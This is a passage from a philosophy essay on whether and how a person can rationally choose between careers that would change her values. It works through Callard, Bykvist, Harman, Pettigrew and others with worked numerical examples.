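According to an argument that Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson, nobody can deliberately acquire a new value. Hartman sets it out as a dilemma. If the value follows from your old values, it isn't really new. If it doesn't, you acquired it by accident, and it isn't your own work.

Callard answers that you can have an inadequate grasp of a value and improve that grasp through your own efforts. Her best example is a liberal arts education. Some students take art history partly to find out what is worth looking at. Unlike ideal customers, they don't know what they want before they pay for it, and they need a teacher's help to see the point of what they are learning. But they don't let the teacher decide who they should become, as a teacher might decide what is good for a small child.

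This also changes Paul's picture of parenthood. Like Harman and Krishnamurthy, Callard thinks that people can learn something about being a parent beforehand, for instance by babysitting. She adds that by the time they decide to have a child, a parent's preferences are neither fully theirs nor alien to them. In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson (2024) objects that you can walk away from babysitting but not from having a child. His point is fair, but it concerns how much is at stake more than how much you can learn beforehand.

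### Does Jane need a special kind of reason?

Katsafanas agrees that people work at acquiring values, but he doesn't think they need proleptic reasons to do it. He used to hate running and wanted to enjoy it. He liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge, so he persisted. Running became easier, and he noticed new things to enjoy, such as his control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running for itself. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and they changed as he went along. The idea that a desire could explain its own growth seems mysterious only if you consider that desire in isolation from all the others.

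Callard could say that Katsafanas was cultivating himself, since running served wishes he already had. But Katsafanas has two other objections that don't depend on this example. The first is that ordinary reasons often don't simply add up. A skilled athlete wants a hard match and also wants to win it. He wouldn't be satisfied by putting rocks in his socks to make the match harder, or by beating children, yet nobody concludes that he has a special reason with two faces. The second is that people hardly ever understand their goals completely. You can know that you are arguing with a friend about who was at fault without noticing that you are jealous. Katsafanas thinks Jane has reason enough to learn to appreciate music because she knows that it seems valuable to her and that people she respects love it, and she wants to find out why.

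Wolfson argues that Callard's account leaves out the partial grasp of value she set out to explain. Jane already has the proximate reason and doesn't yet have the distal one, so neither is a partial grasp of the value of music. He describes her in more ordinary terms, in two ways. In the first, she has heard a piece that baffled and intrigued her, or seen friends absorbed in listening, and she wants to know what she is missing. When her enthusiasm flags, she reminds herself of that experience. In the second, which he thinks is closer to Callard's text, Jane takes no pleasure in music and feels guilty about it. That would also explain her effort, but she would be interested mainly in herself, and could just as well have felt guilty about not appreciating snail-racing.

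Callard offers an example meant to rule out explanations like these. Anne and Sue enjoy music to exactly the same degree, but Sue is satisfied with that, while Anne aspires to appreciate it more. Callard concludes that only Anne has a reason to take the class, although the two want music equally. Wolfson replies that Anne, unlike Sue, is dissatisfied, and that this dissatisfaction is part of what motivates her now. Callard told Marshall that such dissatisfaction isn't just another desire but an attempt to acquire one. It's hard to see why it can't be both, because if Anne is making an attempt now, something about her must be sustaining it now.

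So Katsafanas and Wolfson seem right that Jane's reasons are of a familiar kind. But they don't deny that she can sensibly pursue a value she only partly understands, and the woman choosing a career could use that part of Callard's theory.

### Could you aspire to something corrupting?

Suppose the woman visits a trading floor. The traders are quick, funny and absorbed in their work, and she senses that they have found something she has missed. She finds a mentor, feels embarrassed by her clumsy first efforts, and tries hard to care about what the traders care about. She seems to be in the same position as Jane, but she might be either learning to appreciate something valuable or helping the job to corrupt her.

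Callard thinks nobody can become bad by aspiring. As she told Marshall, aspiring is a form of learning, and you can't learn what isn't so. In her view, people are to blame for their bad values when they culpably failed to aspire to better ones. Someone who wants to be a gangster is merely ambitious, because he wants power and wealth and there is no further value for him to discover.

We can use this to decide what to call the gangster, but it doesn't help the woman, who can't know whether she is aspiring until she knows whether the traders' values are good. In her article on liberal education, Callard assumes that all the changes she discusses are for the better. Wolfson notices that Callard's discussion of gangsters relies on outsiders being able to see that such a life has no value. If they can, then people can sometimes judge a value without acquiring it, and Callard's claim that we can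 know a value only after coming into contact with it is too strong. Outsiders would presumably be judging by the values they already have, which is the narrow approach.

Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, likes the theory but worries that Callard is moralising about what counts as good. Lemmy Kilmister said in 1975 that his group Motörhead would be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. The band could have worked towards that goal as diligently as any music student, by turning up the amplifiers and practising until they could play faster. There may have been something good about that goal, though many people would struggle to say what it was. A test strict enough to exclude every value that looks bad from outside would probably exclude Motörhead's too.

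Thomason also doubts that people can always tell whether they are aspiring. Someone who wants to like yoga may not know whether she is starting to feel relaxed or only telling herself so, and her friends may not know either. She may want to prefer kale to doughnuts mainly because she thinks she is supposed to. The woman would face similar pressure at a bank, from people who admire large bonuses. Wolfson mentions a medical student who sets out to help patients but, after exposure to the money in medicine, becomes a specialist who cares more about his income. He could have started with a good partial grasp of the value of medicine, and it wouldn't have helped him foresee this change.

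Callard also says that a new desire can be the fullest expression of an old one. When the young Alcibiades told Socrates that he wanted to rule the world, Socrates tried to show him that he really wanted wisdom and virtue. But a persuasive banker could tell the woman that her wish to help strangers was really a wish to matter, and that she would matter more with a large office. She would need a standard for deciding which teacher to believe.

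A partial grasp of a value is still some evidence, because it may fade as you learn more. Wolfson has sometimes pursued an interest out of vanity and then realised that he didn't care about it. This fading protects people from empty values but not from corrupting ones, which may be very satisfying. If the woman approved of corrupting values in hindsight, they would already have changed her by then.

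### Refining the values you already have

The woman might do better to get clearer about her present values before trying to acquire new ones. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) study when people should act on their current utilities and when they should stop to refine them. They start from I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information about the world can't lower your expected utility, and they prove something similar about your values.

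In their model, a person begins with a coarse description of her options and refines one by splitting it into more specific versions that she hadn't considered. Suppose law school is the woman's best option and she values it at 50. It then occurs to her that it could lead either to legal aid work or to drafting legislation. She hasn't yet thought about how much she would value each. The model requires her expectations to fit a rule called the Refinement Reflection Principle:

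value of law school now = expected value of [p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₂]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities she will give to legal aid and legislation once she has thought about them, and p is the probability she will then give to law school leading to legal aid. Under this rule, she can expect to change her mind about law school, but not in a particular direction.

Suppose she thinks reflection is equally likely to make her value legal aid at 70 and legislation at 30, or the other way round. If she went to law school without reflecting and was equally likely to end up in either job, the expected value would be 50. If she reflects first, she can aim for the job she values at 70, so reflecting adds 20.

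The main theorem is that refining your best option always raises the expected value of your best choice. The proof is short. The better of two versions is at least as good as any weighted average of them:

max(u₁, u₂) ≥ p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₂

The two sides are equal only if the versions are equally good (leaving aside cases where one version is certain). By the reflection principle, the right-hand side has an expected value equal to what the person's best option is worth to her now. So the left-hand side must have a higher expected value, as long as she isn't sure that the two versions will tie. London and Mohseni guarantee this by assuming that her expectations are spread continuously over the possible results, which makes an exact tie infinitely unlikely. (The example has only two possible results, but the arithmetic works in the same way.)

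They also assume that reflecting subtracts no value and that the decision to reflect isn't evidence about anything. The gain comes from being able to choose between the versions. If the woman could go to law school first and choose her job three years later, she would gain less by thinking about it now. In another theorem they subtract a fixed amount of value for each round of reflection and assume that each round helps less than the one before, with the gains shrinking towards zero. The best policy is then to stop when the next round would subtract more than it adds. If three rounds would add 20, 8 and 3, and each subtracted 5, the woman should stop after the second.

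### Refinement or replacement?

London and Mohseni distinguish their results from the problem of transformative experience. Their theorems apply to people who specify more precisely what they already endorse, not to people who replace one set of values with another.

The reflection principle shows why this restriction is necessary. In the earlier invented numbers, the woman rates the life of a banker who has lost her commitment at 10, but expects to rate it at 80 if she lives it. If working in finance counted as refining her values, she would have to rate that life at 80 today under the principle. She would have to accept the banker's judgement before using the theorem, but she is still trying to decide whether to accept it.

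Even a change that satisfies the principle might not be an improvement. Suppose the woman has finished reflecting and values legal aid and legislation at 50 each. Someone offers her a pill that will raise her utility for one job, chosen at random, to 70 and lower the other to 30. After taking it, she would choose the job she then valued at 70, and the calculation would again show a gain of 20. But by the values she had before the pill, she would have gained nothing. Because the calculation is the same whether she has understood her values better or had them changed at random, the theorem gives her a reason to reflect only if she already trusts what reflection does to her values. This may be hard to judge, because someone who tries to clarify what she means by "helping people" may end up deciding that it was never very important.

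### Values that already attract you

Refinement can still give the woman less to decide. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. While they think only about dividing it or fighting over it, any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want. London and Mohseni also consider one person whose two values favour different options. They prove only that refining an option has some chance of revealing a version that is best by both values, if such a version is possible.

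The woman could try the same thing with her present and future values. Perhaps she and the banker would both rate finance above law school if it came with a fixed monthly donation and a pleasant flat. She could then choose finance on those terms without deciding how much weight the banker's preferences deserve. Refinement could also help with partial bracketing. If she found that her effective altruism combined concern for strangers with disapproval of luxury, and that the banker would reject only the disapproval, she could bracket that and keep her concern for strangers.

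Callard's theory is more useful if something in the banker's outlook already attracts the woman. If she suspects there is more to loving beautiful houses than she has understood, she has a reason to find out before she dismisses it. But a reason to learn to love houses isn't a reason to let people who love houses influence her decision. Katsafanas observes that Callard's aspirants all have models to learn from, and never set out to value something nobody else values. They also start with some inkling of what they are looking for. If the woman gave weight only to values that attracted her in this way, she would still be judging by her present outlook. Someone whose religion did not attract her would then have no influence on her, however well informed and thoughtful that person was.

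## Could someone who has lived with both sets of values decide between them?

The woman choosing a career and the banker she might become each know a different outlook from the inside, so perhaps someone who has lived with both should judge between them. John Stuart Mill relied on such judges in *Utilitarianism* (1861). If all or almost all of those who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, Mill counts it as the more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. A pig's preference for mud over poetry would not count, because the pig has not experienced both.

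In Sumner's (1996) reconstruction, Mill needed a way to rank pleasures because he thought only pleasure was good in itself. The test works well when one person can enjoy both pleasures in the same week. Someone who likes opera and darts can go to one on Tuesday and the other on Thursday with much the same tastes. The test is harder to apply to careers that change what people care about.

Mill knew that many people start out with noble enthusiasms and become lazy and selfish as they get older. He didn't count their choice as evidence for the selfish life, because he thought they had lost the capacity for higher pleasures before they settled for lower ones and could no longer compare the two. The woman fears that finance would do this to her. But the banker might say that her friends in effective altruism have lost the capacity to enjoy a good dinner without feeling guilty. You can't tell a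 lost capacity from an outgrown enthusiasm without already having some idea of which life is better.

### An adviser who knows everything

Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and other philosophers have replaced Mill's judges with an imaginary one. On a full-information theory, what is good for you is roughly what you would want for yourself if you completely understood, and could vividly imagine, all the lives open to you. An imaginary judge could have tried them all, but no real person is ever in that position. Sebo and Paul point out that even after the woman has chosen a career and knows what it is like, she will still be unable to value the others accurately.

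Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable because the adviser has no adequate way to learn what each life is like. If she only reads about the lives, she may miss things that experience alone can teach. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives will change how she experiences the later ones. Suppose one life is that of a farmer who has never left his valley or wondered what lies beyond it. If she has already lived as a banker in London, she can do the farmer's work, but she can't learn what it is like never to have wondered about life elsewhere.

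She could instead forget each life before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. She would then experience every life as the person living it does. But she would need some set of tastes to compare the memories, and the order in which they came back might affect those tastes. Remembering the farm first might make the bank seem frantic, while the reverse order might make the farm seem dull. She could therefore give different verdicts at different times, even though she knew just as much each time.

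Connie Rosati published two more objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. The first is that what is good for you must connect with what you care about, and you may not care what your adviser wants. For example, a woman may freely tell her friends about their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends. If the woman has no empathy, she may not care about the adviser's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like one.

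Rosati also objects that the adviser may not be a possible person. You can compare liquorice ice cream with peach because your preferences stay the same whichever you eat. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. You normally have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

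Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the adviser against Rosati, partly by counting people's personal ideals among the things that already motivate them. He also argues that a good enough memory would let the adviser appreciate very different points of view. That may be right, but she could remember two outlooks perfectly and still not know which to judge by.

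Full-information theorists could also ask less of the adviser. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an adviser who knew everything the woman herself could know. In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument, the writer gwern objects that Sobel requires a judge who never makes mistakes, and that probably no moral theory could supply one. One reader commented that he could easily rank a day with a good book above a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Another suggested that two lives may be incomparable if some fully informed versions of you would recommend one and some the other.

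An adviser like that could correct the woman's mistakes about bankers' hours, or about how much good her donations would do. But she wanted a judge to compare people with very different sensibilities, and anyone who accepts these replies gives up on such comparisons.

### Which ideal self should you trust?

Why anyone should idealise their attitudes is a puzzle. *Against utilitarianism* quotes David Enoch, who compares attitudes to a watch. You check the battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If your watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and you would have no reason to check. Similarly, if the woman's attitudes make things valuable for her, it is unclear why she should prefer the attitudes of an improved self to the ones she has.

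She could answer that she cares about what she would want if she knew more. Then she has to decide which changes to her would count as improvements. Learning the facts presumably would and a blow to the head wouldn't, but many cases are less clear. Ten years in finance would teach her a lot, but might also weaken her concern for strangers. If she uses her present values to decide whether those ten years belong in the ideal process, she is taking the narrow approach. If she leaves the decision to her ideal self, her reasoning is circular, because she can't identify her ideal self until she has chosen the process. And if values depend on attitudes, there is no independent fact about value for the process to track.

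Several processes may also seem equally good to her but lead to different results. She might end up with one set of values if she read philosophy before she met any bankers, and with another if she met the bankers first. What her ideal self wanted would then be indeterminate.

A third worry is that this makes her too passive. She would be treating her values as a fact to discover about an imaginary person, when part of what she is doing at her age is deciding what sort of person to be. If two ideal selves disagree, she has to choose which to listen to. She can still give a great deal of authority to what she would think after careful reflection, but that authority would come from her.

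### Being glad afterwards

Real people can't consult an ideal self, but they can ask how they will feel in hindsight. Harman (2009) starts *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work. This reasoning seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old could argue in the same way for having a baby now, since she would love the child and be glad she had it.

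Harman argues that the girl's later gladness can be reasonable, and need not be a case of love clouding her judgement. A woman who became a mother at fourteen can accept that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She can still reasonably prefer not to have waited, because she loves the child she has.

Harman thinks the mistake lies in a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably believe two things:

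- you will reasonably prefer it in the future;
- you won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

The corresponding principle for beliefs is more plausible. A belief is supposed to be true, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change, so it makes sense to trust a future self who is at least as well placed to know it. But what you can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom you love, which does change. Before she conceives, the girl doesn't love the child, so she doesn't yet have the mother's reason to prefer that it exist.

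If Harman is right, two selves can have the same information, judge equally well and want opposite things, without either being unreasonable. The woman therefore can't infer from the banker's contentment that she ought to want a banker's life now. She can resist that inference without finding anything wrong with the banker's judgement.

Harman thinks that expecting to be glad you did something is usually a good reason to believe you should do it, but that other facts can defeat this reason. For instance, the gladness might be unreasonable, result from misleading evidence, come from love for a particular person, or come from being unable to identify with the person you would otherwise have become. Her example of the last kind is a woman thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. The woman is a bit lazy and likes challenging authority, and doesn't mind either trait. The army would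 make her tough and respectful, and she would come to value being that way. Harman thinks this is not a good reason to join, although she admits that the mistake is less obvious here than in the other cases.

A banker who could no longer imagine wanting to give away most of her income would be in the same position as the reservist. Her gladness would show that finance had changed her, but it would be poor evidence that she had chosen well.

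### Deborah's two possible children

Pettigrew thinks reasoning from hindsight is always mistaken, even about how to spend an evening. He describes Deborah, who has decided to have a baby and must choose between trying now and waiting three months. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. After three months the risk will be gone. At present she would much rather have the healthy child. But if she conceives now, she will probably come to value that particular child above any other she could have had.

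So if Deborah conceives now, she will be glad she did. Pettigrew's objection is that this compares the wrong things. Write U(now) for the utilities she will have later if she conceives now, and U(wait) for those she will have if she waits:

- Reasoning from hindsight compares how U(now) rates the ill child with how U(now) rates the healthy one.
- Pettigrew compares how U(now) rates the ill child with how U(wait) rates the healthy one.

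Since Deborah would love either child equally, Pettigrew's comparison is a tie. He takes a weighted average that also includes her present preferences, and these break the tie in favour of waiting.

Deborah should surely wait, but it is less clear that Pettigrew has found the reason. Suppose she now values having the healthy child at 50 and the ill one at 10, and would later value having whichever child she had at 90. If her present and later selves count equally, waiting scores 70 and conceiving now scores 50. But a child's illness might bring mother and child closer. If she would later value having the ill child at 140, conceiving now would score 75, more than waiting. Pettigrew could avoid this by giving the later self sufficiently less weight. In a similar case from Harman, Mary just about copes with four children, and a fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. Yet she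 would be gladder to have had a fifth child than she would ever be to have been prudent. Harman concludes that you can't settle these choices by asking which option would leave you gladder.

Pettigrew's comparison is more convincing when only taste is involved. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus. One comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and you are served the sorbet. The other comes with a pill that makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and you are served the ice cream. Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet. But you should obviously choose the menu with the sorbet, because you will love what you are served instead of hating it.

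### Judging a life only while you lead it

Krister Bykvist had already defended a rule of this kind. In his main example, a bachelor is wondering whether to marry. If he marries, he will become a perfectionist about marriage, decide that his own falls short, and prefer to be single. If he stays single, his standards will remain lower and he will prefer to be married. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, represents cases like this with a grid, in which positive numbers stand for favouring a life, negative numbers for disliking it, and zero for indifference:

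| | View of being married | View of being single |
|---|---|---|
| If he marries | −2 | 0 |
| If he stays single | 8 | 6 |

There seems to be no neutral position from which to choose, since each self recommends what the other has. Bykvist's solution is to ask each self only about its own life:

life A is better for you than life B if you would favour A, while leading it, more than you would favour B, while leading it

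The man would rate his life at −2 if he married and at 6 if he stayed single, so it is better for him to stay single. If he does, he will go on thinking that marriage would have been better still. Bykvist considers this opinion irrelevant because it is about a life the man isn't leading. Bykvist had used the same idea in *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) to say what you ought to do for your own sake.

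Bykvist defends ignoring what the other selves think, though this may seem wasteful. He imagines a choice between two lives, where living one would make you hate both, at −20 each, and living the other would make you love both, at 20 each. If you added up the two selves' scores, each life would get zero. But you would detest one life while living it and love the other, so they can hardly be equally good for you.

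Bykvist also considers whether better information would bring the two selves into agreement. If the bachelor learned that he wouldn't enjoy being married, he might stop wanting to be married. This works for wishes that depend on your continuing to have them, as a wish to go dancing usually does, but not for ideals. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if he stops caring about honesty. The woman's commitment to helping strangers is also an ideal, so telling her that she will lose it gives her no reason to give it up.

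### The three careers again

In the circle that Sebo and Paul describe, each of the woman's three possible selves would prefer one of the other careers. They present this as a problem for judging each career only by the preferences she would have in it. Bykvist discusses three lives with the same structure. Suppose the ratings are as follows:

| | Academia | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic self | 60 | 70 | 40 |
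| Lawyer self | 5 | 40 | 90 |
| Banker self | 65 | 10 | 50 |

One natural principle is that a life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you led. But suppose you could become an academic, a lawyer or a banker. You would prefer law to academia as either an academic or a lawyer, finance to law as either a lawyer or a banker, and academia to finance as either a banker or an academic. The principle then implies that law is better for you than academia, finance is better than law, and academia is better than finance. Bykvist rejects the principle, partly because it leads to circles like this.

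Under his own rule, the woman compares 60, 40 and 50, and academia is best. The ranking can't be circular, because each career gets a single number. So she can judge each career by the preferences that go with it, as Sebo and Paul's narrow answer requires, and still avoid their paradox. The paradox arises only if she also asks each self to rank the careers it didn't choose.

Averaging each column would also avoid the circle, but finance would then win with 60, against about 43 for academia and 40 for law. It would win mostly because the lawyer, who has never worked in finance, gave it 90.

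Bykvist's rule requires her to compare how strongly different selves feel, but utilities have no common scale. He replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also points out that some cases don't require comparing strength. If she would like her life as an academic and dislike her life as a banker, academia is better for her, however strong either feeling is.

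As an academic, she would still regret her choice, since she would rather be a lawyer. Dennis McKerlie thinks regret should count separately. In an example of his that Bykvist reports, someone is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never having written a book that properly expressed his best ideas. Bykvist accepts that such regret matters, but says it should already be included in how the person feels about his life as a whole. If the academic's 60 already reflects her wish to be a lawyer, subtracting more for regret would count it twice.

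McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, otherwise agrees with Bykvist, though in very general terms. McKerlie accepts that if your choice will create one of two future selves with conflicting preferences, prudence requires you to create the one with more wellbeing. This leaves open what wellbeing is, so someone who thinks that a good life requires knowledge or friendship could agree with McKerlie and still reject Bykvist's way of measuring wellbeing by a person's attitude to their own life.

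### What Bykvist's rule leaves undecided

Bykvist's rule is meant for judging which life is better for you. An effective altruist mainly wants to know which career would do more good for everyone, and the rule doesn't address that.

The rule also favours lives that make people easy to please. For instance, it seems to recommend entering the closet that leaves people caring only about having been inside it. Bykvist can resist this in two ways. He counts only preferences that have passed certain tests, such as being autonomous, and he allows that the rule might apply only between equally worthwhile lives. But someone then has to judge which preferences are autonomous or which lives are worthwhile, so the woman again needs a standard.

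Bykvist also assumes, for simplicity, that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, and he says his theory doesn't deal with conflicts between attitudes at different times. The woman has this kind of conflict too, since her life in finance would begin with her present ideals and end without them. She would rate that life differently as a young committed donor than as an older banker, so "how you feel while you are leading it" doesn't determine which rating to use.

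### When experience of both helps

Experienced people can still be useful judges. Harman's account of the evening she spent on her paper suggests one way to tell when they are. Getting the paper done made things go better, which was both why she should work and why she would be glad she had. So the woman can ask people who have changed careers why they approve of the change. Suppose a former charity worker says that in finance he gives away ten times what he used to earn. That fact matters by her own values, and she might not have known it. If he says instead that he has stopped feeling he owes strangers anything, and that this is a great relief, he is mostly telling her which values he ended up with.

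If she stopped there, she might miss something he has learned that she can't yet appreciate. Perhaps he discovered that constant guilt had made him unkind to people close to him, and that this matters more than she thinks. She is taking the narrow approach when she judges his reasons by whether they already move her, and she may dismiss a real discovery.

It would help her to hear from people who moved from charity to finance and from people who moved the other way. If each group prefers its current career, both may just be attached to the life they have now. If both groups prefer charity, the order in which they tried the two careers can't explain it. People also tend to leave jobs they dislike, so bankers who went to work for a charity after losing their jobs in a crash might be better witnesses than those who resigned in disgust. And if both groups cared more about money than they had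 at twenty, she would still want to know whether experience had taught them that it matters more or they just had new expenses, such as mortgages.

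## Can you give unfamiliar values some weight without giving them equal weight?

If nobody can say which of the selves of the woman choosing a career judges best, she could let all of them influence the decision, some more than others. Pettigrew compares a person to a university, a single institution made up of different people in different years. The present self is like its chief executive, who decides for all the selves until the next one takes over. In a short 2021 article, Pettigrew writes that the present self owes the others "something akin to a moral duty". She must give some weight to future selves, because her decisions affect them, and to past selves if she has benefited from their sacrifices. But she may be allowed to give her own values "a bit more weight".

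### The weighted average

Pettigrew thinks the woman should use only her present beliefs about what is likely to happen. All her selves want beliefs that are true, so none of them can complain if she goes by the best evidence she has. But a later self who loves beautiful houses could complain if she consulted only her present desires. So she averages the utilities and leaves the probabilities alone:

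U_G(s) = α₁ × U₁(s) + α₂ × U₂(s) + … + αₙ × Uₙ(s)

EU(a) = sum over s of [P(s, given a) × U_G(s)]

The symbols mean the following:

- a is an option, such as going into finance;
- s is a state, which is one way things might turn out, including how her values would develop;
- U₁(s) to Uₙ(s) are the utilities that her past, present and future selves in that state give to what happens in it;
- α₁ to αₙ are the weights of those selves, each between 0 and 1 and together adding up to 1;
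- U_G(s) is the resulting utility for the whole group of selves;
- P(s, given a) is her present probability for the state if she chooses the option;
- EU(a) is the option's total, and she should choose an option with the highest.

In the invented numbers from earlier, the woman gives a 70 percent chance to a life in finance without her present commitments. She values that life at 10, but would value it at 80 if she led it. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives the later self a weight of w. The life is then worth 10 + 70w, and finance scores:

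0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (10 + 70w) = 37 + 49w

Law school scores 50, so finance scores higher if w is more than about 0.27. The ex ante privilege view amounts to setting w at 0, and the equal weight view to setting it at 0.5. Pettigrew allows her to choose a number in between.

A self has a say only about states in which she exists. For example, the banker helps evaluate a career in finance, but not law school. Bykvist also ignores what people would have thought of lives they never led, but Pettigrew lets the woman's past and present selves help rate each career too.

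He prefers an average to other kinds of compromise because it stays as close as possible to what the selves think. Suppose one self values finance at 10 and another values it at 80, while both value law at 50. The average is 45 for finance and 50 for law. A compromise of 45 and 70 would be further from both selves. More generally, if a compromise isn't a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self.

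But the order in which you do the averaging can matter, as Hild showed for groups. In Pettigrew's illustration, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home, which both value at 0. Maura would value a film about the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and Noni the other way round. Maura is 75 percent sure that the film is about the president, while Noni is 75 percent sure that it's a drama. Each of them therefore expects a value of 1 from going:

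0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1

If they average these totals, they should go. But if they first average their utilities for each kind of film, the result is −1 for both kinds, so they should stay at home.

The same thing can happen to one person who expects that learning something will change what she wants. Pettigrew's solution is to describe the possible outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of her selves would care about. This is a lot to ask of the woman, who would have to know what bankers care about before she could set up the calculation.

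### Putting two selves on one scale

She also needs the selves' utilities to be on the same scale. Pettigrew measures one self's utilities by the risks that self would take. You give any two numbers, say 0 and 100, to the outcomes she considers worst and best. If she is indifferent between law school and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome and a 40 percent chance of the worst, her utility for law school is 60. But you chose the 0 and the 100 arbitrarily, so you can't tell from this how her 60 compares with the banker's.

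To average the two selves' utilities, their scales must have the same zero as well as the same unit. If the same people rated every option, a common unit would be enough, because adding 100 to all of one person's utilities would raise every option's average by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. But the banker exists only if the woman goes into finance. If you added 100 to all the banker's utilities, they would represent the banker's preferences just as well as before, but this would raise finance's average without changing law school's.

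Economists and philosophers have suggested several ways to compare different people's utilities, but Pettigrew finds that none of the standard ones works here. One is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. He imagines Michael, who keeps thinking up more horrifying tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and is set at 0. This raises his utility for everything else, including lemon ice cream, even though imagining tortures can't make ice cream better for him.

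John Harsanyi proposed that you imagine being each person and ask which you would rather be. The woman would have to ask, for instance, whether it would be worse to be herself and fail her exams or to be the banker and lose her house. If Paul is right about transformative experiences, she can't empathise with the banker well enough to answer.

Another proposal, adapted from Jacob Ross's work on moral uncertainty, is to find outcomes that a person's present and future selves value equally. Aneri, who is deciding whether to join the police, might expect to keep liking chocolate ice cream exactly as much as she does now. But she values whole lives, and each of them includes a job. If she comes to value being a police officer more, she will also value being a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream more. At most, the difference in value between a life with chocolate and the same life with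 vanilla will stay the same, which fixes only the unit for comparing the two selves' values.

Pettigrew therefore compares differences. Suppose the woman now values legal aid work at 60, corporate law at 45 and a certain life in finance at 10. If she can judge that the banker would value that life more than she does by the same 15 points that separate legal aid from corporate law, then the banker values it at 25. A second such judgement, about a life that the banker values differently, would fix the banker's whole scale, just as two known temperatures are enough to mark the scale on a thermometer.

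He thinks it reasonable to expect people to make these judgements. That may be so for someone looking back on a change, but the woman has to make them in advance. She could ask bankers who used to work for charities, though they might misremember how they felt. Her estimate also has to be fairly accurate. If the banker would actually value the drifted life at 60 instead of 80, finance would need a weight of about 0.37 instead of 0.27 to win.

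### If you can't beat them, join them

Even with a perfect scale, Pettigrew argues, giving all your selves equal weight can have terrible results. He calls this the Stoic objection, since it has to do with changing your values to suit the world when you can't change the world to suit your values. Suppose you live in an oppressive society and have two options. You can adapt, in which case the oppression will continue but you will come to approve of it. Or you can work for reform, which will make society somewhat less oppressive and leave your values as they are. Your past, present and future selves have these utilities, where m is less than n and n is less than k:

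| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt | m | m | k |
| Reform | n | n | n |

With equal weights, adapting scores (2m + k) / 3 and reform scores n. So you should adapt whenever:

k > 3n − 2m

If m is 4, n is 6 and k is 12, the right-hand side is 10. Adapting scores about 6.7 and reform scores 6, so by these scores you should learn to love the oppression, even though you could reduce it instead and would now prefer to. Leaving out your past self would raise the average for adapting to 8.

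The oppressed affect the sum only as far as your selves care about them, and the self who has adapted no longer cares. Pettigrew finds it intolerable that anyone should prefer to adapt in these circumstances.

He also thinks something is wrong in milder cases. If you give up your values because other values would be easier to satisfy, people may say that you have sold out, even if your new values aren't wicked. They may also wonder whether you were ever really committed to the old ones.

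### Do people's values adapt to their work?

Pettigrew cites a study by Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, as evidence that police training makes recruits more conformist, but the study found no such change. The researchers gave 81 recruits to an English police force a questionnaire about ten kinds of values in their second week of training. Nine months later, after the recruits had done some police work with experienced officers, 63 completed it. The researchers analysed the answers of the 39 who took part both times.

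In the second week, these recruits already valued conformity and power more, and independence of thought and action less, than 912 other Britons of similar ages did. None of the ten values changed significantly over the next nine months. People whose values suit police work seem more likely to join the police, and the training doesn't seem to give them those values.

Bardi and colleagues also followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students from the start of their first year to the start of their third. The psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power, but applicants to the two subjects already differed in this way 8 to 11 months before the courses began. Neither group moved significantly further towards the values of its subject. But psychology students who were considering a money-making career by their third year had come to care less about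 the welfare of people close to them, which might worry the woman. The researchers couldn't tell whether the career plans had caused this change or resulted from it.

The clearest evidence that people adapt came from 151 Poles who had moved to Britain and who answered a questionnaire within three months of arriving, then again after 9 and 18 months. The researchers compared their ten values with those of Britons of roughly the same age, and the size of the overall difference fell from .31 to .26 and then to .16. Even here, only two values changed significantly when tested individually. One was independence, which the migrants valued about as much as Britons did at first and more by the end.

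Bardi and colleagues suggest that people's values change more when more of their life changes. A police officer who values independence can still be independent in her hobbies, but migrants have to get used to a new language, new neighbours and a new culture. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) cites the study for its findings about emigration.

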